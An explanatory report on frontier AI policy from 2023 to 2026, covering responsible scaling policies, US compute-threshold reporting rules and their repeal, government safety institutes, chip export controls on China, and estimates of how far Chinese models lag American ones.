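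### Conditional pause or licence to scale

People who worried about catastrophic risks from AI disagreed from the start about whether these policies were a way to pause. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (posted as evhub, 2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should push companies to write that condition into their policies. He also thought companies would accept strict rules more readily if the rules applied only to future models, because companies give up future profits more easily than present ones. He hoped governments would eventually turn the voluntary policies into law.

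In a comment reproduced in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one critic, James Payor, suggested that "AGI Scaling Policy" would be a more honest name. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) He thought the word "responsible" implied that there was no reason to stop, and so made it harder to organise a halt. Other critics doubted that the policies' conditions would ever force a company to stop. To train an ASL-3 model, Anthropic mainly needed better security, regular tests and a written definition of ASL-4. A well-funded company that wanted to continue could probably manage all three.

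Both sides had a point, since the policies let scaling continue by default but required a stop under certain conditions. They disagreed largely about the default. Many critics wanted all frontier development to stop until someone could show that it was safe, while the policies let a company continue until a test showed danger. ARC Evals had openly said it wanted policies that "don't prevent development when it's safe".

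Holden Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea. In *We're not ready*, an essay from the time of the dispute, he found it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or advancing in small steps with pauses between them. But when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of these policies. He recalled that the aims were to make companies build safeguards sooner, try out rules that governments could adopt, and spread agreement about the risks.

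By then Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and had led the rewriting of its policy, so he had an interest in presenting the change as consistent with the original plan. The exception in METR's 2023 proposal supports his account of what the designers wanted, because it shows that they did not expect a careful company to pause forever while others continued. But it does not settle what Anthropic promised, since the company had written that it would pause, that it would arrange its finances for a pause, and that rivals' dangerous models would not excuse its own. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily read this as a promise to stop even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

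### Whether a threshold stopped any training run

No developer reported stopping a training run before 2025 because a model had reached a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic still placed all its models at ASL-2. OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, at medium for biological threats, which allowed their release. Google DeepMind was still putting its framework in place. A company could have stopped a run without telling anyone, but it would have had no reason to do so under its framework while its models were rated below the thresholds.

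The ratings are less certain. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. The thresholds were also open to interpretation. Pistillo notes that observers could reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, the phrase in OpenAI's framework. At both companies, the people who stood to lose from a stop also controlled the tests and decided what the results meant.

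Capabilities meanwhile rose substantially, with no stop in development. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model when the company published its framework. By January 2025, Pistillo judged that o1 and the newly announced o3 had meaningfully surpassed GPT-4. The frameworks may still have slowed development slightly by moving staff from capability research to testing and security, but the companies published no figures showing how much.

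By early 2025, OpenAI's models were close to the company's limit for release. OpenAI reported that deep research, a system that searches the web and writes long reports, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats when tested without safeguards. Reaching that point would have raised the system's risk score to high. OpenAI would then have needed effective safeguards before releasing it, but could have continued developing it.

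## US reporting rules, government testing and repeal, October 2023 to December 2025

The companies could rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they liked, but in the autumn of 2023 the US government began to require information from frontier developers by law. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order instructs federal agencies, and most of this one told them to write guidance, plans and reports. Section 4.2, however, led to duties for the companies that trained the largest models.

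### What developers had to report

Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps presidents ensure American industry can supply the country's defence. The act lets the president demand reports from companies, inspect their records and take sworn testimony. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters.

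The developers' duties concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good, or could easily become good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One example was making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. A company that was developing such a model, or that showed it intended to, had to tell the government about:

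- any training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking, influencing events through software, and models copying themselves. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests.

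Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, even if they had no plans to train a frontier model.

The order set temporary thresholds for both duties, which Commerce could later change. A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A cluster counted if it sat in a single data centre, had fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The two main thresholds fit together:

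10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs use well under a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of that maximum, a cluster at the threshold would need about a month to train a model large enough to require reporting. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so such a cluster would contain about 100,000 of them.

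Section 4.2 required companies to file reports but gave the government no power to forbid, delay or limit a training run, and no test result obliged a company to stop training. In this respect the order was weaker than the companies' own frameworks. TIME's *The 3 Most Important AI Policy Milestones of 2023* (2023) reported that experts interviewed soon after the signing thought Biden had reached the limits of his powers and that anything more forceful would need a law from Congress. Biden also used the order to promote AI development, for example by setting a policy of attracting foreign AI specialists to work and stay in the United States.

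### The survey and the draft rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning models of this kind. In October the department reported that the companies had told it about their red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large clusters.

The order therefore changed what companies disclosed to the government, but not what they disclosed to the public. The bureau had to treat the answers as confidential business information, and the public did not see them. Some companies might have shared part of this information anyway under their White House commitments.

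On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace the one-off survey with quarterly reports. Under the draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or planned one within the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions about training, security and test results. The company would have 30 days to answer these and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. After its last large run or cluster purchase, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

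The draft contained no waiting period, so a company could send its notice on 15 April and start training the next morning, before the bureau had read it. The draft covered post-training as well as pre-training. It also dropped the condition that a cluster had to be in a single data centre. Under that condition, a company could have avoided reporting a cluster by splitting its chips between two sites.

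The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected reporting to take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, the work of about two and a half full-time employees. The bureau had an incentive to underestimate the work, but even ten times as many hours would have required only about 25 people.

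The rule apparently never took effect. It was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the order the bureau had based it on. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could demand similar reports without a new law.

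### Whether any model crossed the threshold

When the bureau proposed its rule, it noted that the threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". Estimates by Epoch AI agree:

| Model | Launched | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
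| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460% |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3, from Musk's company xAI, as the first model above the threshold. xAI released it in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order on 20 January. Grok 3 still appears to have crossed the threshold while the order was in force, because the order applied to training and xAI had done most of that earlier. In early January, Musk announced that pre-training was complete and had used ten times as much compute as Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so ten times that would be three times the threshold.

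Musk's claim is physically plausible. xAI's data centre had around 100,000 H100s, which could perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations in about three months at 40% of their peak speed. Musk had a product to promote, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 relies partly on statements by him and xAI, but he would have had to exaggerate threefold for the run to have stayed within the threshold. xAI therefore probably crossed it while Biden's order still applied. It is not publicly known whether xAI reported the run.

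Other companies may also have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4.5's compute from its benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could be above the threshold. Epoch AI gives no figure for o1, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024, and its data exclude models that companies never made public.

Companies might still have kept their models small to avoid reporting. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest training runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-4, the first model above 10²⁶ would have come out in about March 2024, but none did until eleven months later.

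The order probably did not cause this gap. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were below 40% of the threshold, so they could have been much larger without their developers having to report them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes two other proposed causes: companies did not have enough chips, and researchers found cheaper ways to improve models than larger pre-training runs. The gap also closed quickly. Grok 3 came 23 months after GPT-4 and used about 22 times as much compute, whereas growth of 4.6-fold a year would have given about 19 times as much.

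### A burden on developers, or a way to gather information

From the start, free-market commentators warned that the order was a first step towards overregulation. When the bureau proposed its quarterly reports, Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to its use of compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Even people who took the risks of AI seriously saw a political problem. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that rules aimed at future dangers impose reporting duties and paperwork immediately, while their benefits come later. He thought people might also see such rules as barriers that discourage new companies from trying to reach the frontier.

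The order appears to have imposed little burden. Companies had to answer one survey, and the regular reports that were meant to follow never began. The concern about new companies is more serious, because a fixed cost usually hurts small firms most, but a firm that can afford 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips can also afford staff to do the reporting. xAI, the newest of the leading developers, trained the first model known to have passed the threshold.

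The critics have a stronger case if they mean what the order might have become. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The order required Commerce to update the threshold regularly, and Commerce could have raised it to cover fewer models or left it alone. A government that knows about every large training run is also in a better position to start requiring permission for them. None of this had happened by January 2025, so it could have slowed development by then only if companies had changed their plans in anticipation, and there is no sign that they did.

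Officials described the aim as gathering information. Alan Estevez, who led the bureau, said the draft rule would "help us understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems" (ITPro, *The US government wants big tech to prove how secure its AI*). In the draft, the bureau also said it wanted to know whether military suppliers could rely on these models. It also wanted to know whether the government needed to act to "stimulate development" of them, so it was prepared to use the reports to speed development up.

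The order is much better described as a way to gather information than as something that held developers back. A developer that has to show its test results to the government might test more carefully and release a model later, but there is no known case of this. People who wanted more oversight did not think reporting was enough. One of them, quoted in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, called the reporting of training runs an important step but added that "much more is needed".

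### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, officials from 28 countries met AI executives and researchers at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of powerful AI and agreed to work together to reduce them. Britain turned a task force led by the investor Ian Hogarth into the AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test the most powerful models. The United States set up an institute of the same name within NIST.

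At the summit, leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing their models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, and no law gave either institute a right to access models. The companies also published descriptions of their safety policies for the summit. Researchers found that many of these policies fell short of the practices the British government had recommended, and TIME noted that none of the companies let safety testers check their training data.

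Some of the promised access followed. Anthropic gave the UK institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model to test before releasing it in June 2024. On 29 August the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could recommend changes but not block a release.

The two institutes then jointly tested how much OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could help with biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tested how well Claude's safeguards withstood attempts to get around them. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude in October 2024, and the institutes published their report on it in November. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in early December, and the institutes published their report on it later that month. Developers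 could see results earlier, but the public could read the findings only after the models were released.

The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Determining whether the tests delayed either release would require knowing how many days the testers had and when each company originally planned to launch. Neither company announced that it had delayed a release or interrupted a training run to wait for the results. A short delay is possible because preparing access for outsiders takes staff time, but it need not have slowed work on the next model.

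Later policy gives some idea of how much time governments could hope for before a model's release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That order is also voluntary, and Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that it does not require licensing.

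Leicht considered the institutes the main success of the period because governments had used almost no political capital to set them up and had not burdened companies. For the same reason, the institutes were unlikely to slow companies down.

### The reversal under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through a broader order that cancelled many of Biden's policies. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever hindered that goal, and write an action plan within 180 days.

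The revocation removed only a legal duty to report training plans. A developer that wanted to train a larger model was as free to do so on 19 January as on 21 January.

The new administration nevertheless presented regulation as a threat to the industry's growth. In February, at the Paris summit that followed those at Bletchley and Seoul, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argued that removing safety rules does not reliably speed up innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and well-designed ones can help companies work more efficiently. But as he acknowledged, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. These are often expensive to follow and can push firms to design better products. A questionnaire like the one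 in Biden's order is not expensive to answer and does not push firms to redesign their products, so the order is a poor test of either view.

Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats both changes as part of a wider move away from the language of safety. The changes removed no limits on developers, because neither institute had been able to impose any. Model testing also continued. The US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in place in 2026, when CAISI made similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Measured by these agreements, the US government had access to more companies' models under Trump than under Biden.

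The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation" and includes measures against state AI laws. Trump took those measures further that December in an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The plan also aims to build up testing of AI models and keep the government at the forefront of evaluating their national security risks, which continues much of Biden's approach to testing.

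The plan's support for data centres was the part most likely to affect the pace of development. The administration proposed to shorten environmental reviews for data centres, open federal land to them and their power plants, and expand the electricity grid. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres. Unlike revoking the reporting rules, these measures could give developers more data centres and electricity to train larger models.

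Before Trump took office, Biden was already helping developers build larger computing clusters while asking them to report their largest ones. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, he signed an order to make federal sites available for large AI data centres. The order, published in the Federal Register, cites American competitiveness as a reason for building them. Trump revoked that order too, but replaced it with his own.

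The timing makes it hard to credit the reversal with any progress in 2025. xAI had finished pre-training Grok 3 before Trump took office, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 five weeks after the revocation, which is too little time to train it from scratch. Data centres usually take a year or more to build, so developers can have trained few, if any, of the models they released by December 2025 in data centres built because of the July plan.

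## Chip export controls on China, 2023 to 2025

Trump revoked Biden's reporting order but kept most of Biden's export controls on AI chips. These controls required sellers to get a government licence before shipping chips to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had also run the reporting survey, usually refused licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. Unlike the survey, a refused licence can reduce a developer's computing power, an effect Washington wanted only in China.

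### Which chips Nvidia could sell

The first broad rule, dated 7 October 2022, restricted only chips that reached limits on both their arithmetic speed and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Large models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly pass partial results to each other, so a fast connection was a reasonable sign that a chip suited large training runs. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits. Nvidia kept their arithmetic speed, cut the connection to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Programmers could offset much of the effect of the slower connection by having the chips exchange less data.

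On 17 October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection limit and began to judge chips by processing power alone, using two measures:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Chips do fewer operations a second on longer numbers, so multiplying the rate by the number's length in bits makes the figures comparable. An H800 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a total of about 15,800, above the new limit of 4,800. The density measure kept sellers from avoiding that limit by making chips a quarter of the size for customers to mount in groups of four. Even a chip with a total of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92.

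The bureau also wanted advance notice of sales of chips in a middle band below those limits. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell narrowly outside this band. Its total of 2,368 was below the 2,400 at which the band began, and its density of 2.9 was below the 3.2 at which the band included chips with lower totals.

| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Connection (GB/s) | Performance density | Sales to China |
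|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Legal until April 2025, licensed again from August 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Restricted until January 2026 |

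Neither measure covered memory. A chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. The H20 had faster memory than the H100, which made it good for running finished models, though it was poor for pre-training. It became more valuable when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, because developers train those models partly by having them write out long solutions. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* complained that H20s kept reaching China for months after this became clear.

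### Tightened, withdrawn and reversed

On 2 December 2024, the bureau banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. China could not make enough of its own. The ban did not cover memory already built into a permitted chip, so H20 sales continued.

Biden's last large change was the "AI diffusion" rule of 13 January 2025. It would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could import, exempted about 18 close allies, and required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in his reporting order. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so exporters never had to follow its main requirements. The rule would have mattered most in places such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent chips that they cannot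 buy.

Trump was at first stricter about the H20. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. On 8 December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue. The government approved sales in January 2026, too late to affect any 2025 model. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

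RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) called the enforcement record "too little, too late". For the first year of the controls, Chinese developers could legally buy a chip that matched the best American one in arithmetic speed, and one of them soon used it to train a capable model.

### DeepSeek's training runs

DeepSeek, a company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, the following month. Its technical report on V3 describes a training run of about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or roughly eight weeks. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

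6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, yet it scores about four points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1-mini and scores three points higher, but three points lower than the full o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1's, as a guess, at ten times that.

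V3 was weaker evidence that the controls had failed than many people thought. The widely quoted figure of about $6 million was DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of renting the chips for that one training run. It left out the company's earlier experiments, and Epoch AI notes that experiments take up most of the compute that AI companies pay for. The H800s were also legal to buy for much of 2023, so V3 is better evidence of a loophole in the first rule than of how well the later limits worked. RAND adds that controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A country with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can find 2,048 for its best team, but it has more trouble finding enough for ten such teams, their experiments and their customers.

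DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times the compute for the same result, with weaker training methods doubling the requirement and weaker data doubling it again. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it. The company planned to fix this with more pre-training compute.

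### Other developers, and delayed models

Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research on their next models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. A former ByteDance researcher, cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, said that shortages of chips and good data had led some labs to train on Claude's outputs rather than build their own training systems. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the chip shortage also makes Chinese labs less attractive to researchers, who have less freedom to try new ideas there.

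Delayed models are better evidence of a chip shortage than complaints from company leaders, who may want to excuse a weak product or attract government help. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the report, the attempts repeatedly failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and missed a launch planned for May. If that account is right, the direct cause of the delay was Beijing's wish to replace American chips, and the American controls contributed indirectly by making the replacement urgent.

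A clearer case came in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, had delayed its releases after losing access to advanced chips. The US had just tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Zhipu may have lacked the chips to serve customers rather than to train models, so the report doesn't prove that development slowed. Still, it is stronger evidence of a delay to a developer's schedule than exists for either the pause letter or Biden's reporting order.

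### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented compute

Chinese companies bought chips ahead of the export restrictions. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had about 10,000 A100s before October 2022. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year and $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The October 2023 rule would have blocked most of the 2024 order, but the A800 order shows how much companies could stockpile while a weaker limit applied. Stockpiled chips become less useful over time, however, because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity.

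Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. 80,000 Hours describes one network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips after replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. At about $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, more than twice what DeepSeek used to train V3. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An extra 140,000 chips would be a lot for any single company but a modest number for a country whose rivals were building clusters of 100,000 chips each.

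Chinese companies got more compute by renting chips than by smuggling them. Renting was mostly legal because the rules covered chip sales, not remote use. According to 80,000 Hours, Tencent rents top chips from the American company Oracle, ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, and most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew with suitcases of hard drives containing their training data to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. If each server held the usual eight chips, they had more chips than DeepSeek used for V3. Council on Foreign Relations experts later discussed a White House statement that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had trained its Kimi K3 model on banned chips in Thailand.

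The controls are leaky, but enforcement had an effect where governments tried it. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, and Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

The leaks were also too small for China to catch up with the United States in AI compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. That threefold ratio understates the gap because the American chips are better. A Federal Reserve analysis quoted by Just Security put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five to one.

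### How many months behind

Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest just before a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024.

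For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150 in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The first Chinese model to score at least as high was Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which scores 150.85 and was released eight months later, on 7 April 2026. If a score up to one point lower also counts, the first was Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, released a week before GLM-5.1.

The allowance matters more for OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April 2025 and scored 147.1. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of that score less than seven months later, but no Chinese model passed it until Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release. Any single lag is therefore uncertain by at least a couple of months.

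These lags are also measured between releases. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues, in an article on how a US slowdown would affect China, that American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies rush theirs out. The article adds about two months to the lag for this reason. The two-month figure is a guess, but the real lag is probably longer than the gap between releases.

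A steady lag in months does not mean that Chinese progress was steady. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by about 6 ECI points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived. A seven-month lag is worth

6 × 7/12 = 3.5 points at the slower rate

14 × 7/12 ≈ 8.2 points at the faster rate

Chinese developers could stay seven months behind American ones only by speeding up as well. If American models had sped up to 14 points a year while Chinese models stayed at 6, the lag would have grown from seven months to about ten after one year and nearly seventeen after two. The lag did not grow like that, so whatever else the controls did before the end of 2025, they did not stop Chinese developers from accelerating roughly as fast as American ones.

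Chinese models' lag behind American ones narrowed in the first half of 2026. Kimi K3, released that July, trailed the American frontier by a little over four months by Epoch AI's method. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. American and British officials judged K3 closer to six months behind in cyberattack skills. By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting estimates that the lag might grow to nine months.

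### What the compute gap should have produced

None of these figures shows how far behind China would have been without the controls. A calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, comes closest. According to ChinaTalk's summary, IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it concludes that this advantage alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The observed lag is only about half that, and IFP credits distillation with recovering about 6.5 months for the Chinese labs.

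If both sides improve at the same rate, a simple formula links a compute ratio to a lead:

lead in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

For a ratio of 16 to give a lead of 13 months, effective compute has to grow about 13-fold a year, which is plausible. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.6-fold a year, and *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every eight or nine months between 2012 and 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives 12- to 13-fold growth a year.

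The ratio of 16 is less certain. The Federal Reserve's national shares give a ratio of about five, from which the same formula predicts a lead of about eight months. That is close to the lag Epoch AI observed, so there would be almost no discrepancy for distillation to explain. A comparison between leading labs is probably a better guide to frontier models, since the national totals include chips used to recommend videos and run other companies' software. But the conclusion that China is much closer than its compute would suggest depends heavily on which ratio is used.

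The formula also assumes that new methods reach both countries at the same time. ChinaTalk calls the wider advantage of following "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. Chinese labs can read about techniques that American labs have shown to work, hire people who know them, and buy training data a few months later for a fraction of its original price. ChinaTalk estimates that drafting as a whole shortens China's lag by somewhat more than 6.5 months, and that without it China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

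### How much distillation explains

Chinese companies almost certainly copied American models at scale. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a later count from Anthropic of more than 180 million messages by five firms in five months. Anthropic sells Claude and wants tighter controls on compute and distillation, so it has an interest in these findings.

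Whether those exchanges were worth half of a 13-month lead is a separate question. The best public test comes from DeepSeek, which trained existing Qwen models on R1's solutions. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems and 62% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 97% and 72%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 34% on the science questions. Epoch AI estimates that this kind of copying, called distillation, saved several times the compute on the science questions and hundreds of times or more on the mathematics, so the answer depends on what is measured. Anson Ho, who wrote the estimate, tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" over a broad range of skills. IFP's 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold saving, which is consistent with that guess.

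Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical, judging the effect of the campaigns Anthropic first reported to be very mixed. It notes that developers commonly use other companies' models just to clean and sort their existing data. Distilled answers also cannot replace the trial-and-error training behind strong reasoning, which a lab must still run on its own chips. The documented campaigns date mostly from 2026 or shortly before, so they can hardly explain the average lag since 2023.

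Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, which is now providing a rough test of IFP's view. If IFP is right and nobody finds a way round the defences, the Chinese lag should grow by several months. But the US government closed much of the chip rental market at about the same time, so a longer lag could come from either change.

### Controls, capital and Chinese chip factories

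IFP's calculation converts the whole compute gap into months, but export controls are only one cause of the gap. Chinese companies also have less money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Brookings lists limited capital, along with the controls, as a constraint, especially on start-ups.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites public reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together, these differences give American companies 1.6 × 4 = 6.4 times as much compute for the year. At the growth rate implied by IFP, the price difference accounts for about two months of the American lead and the spending difference for more than six.

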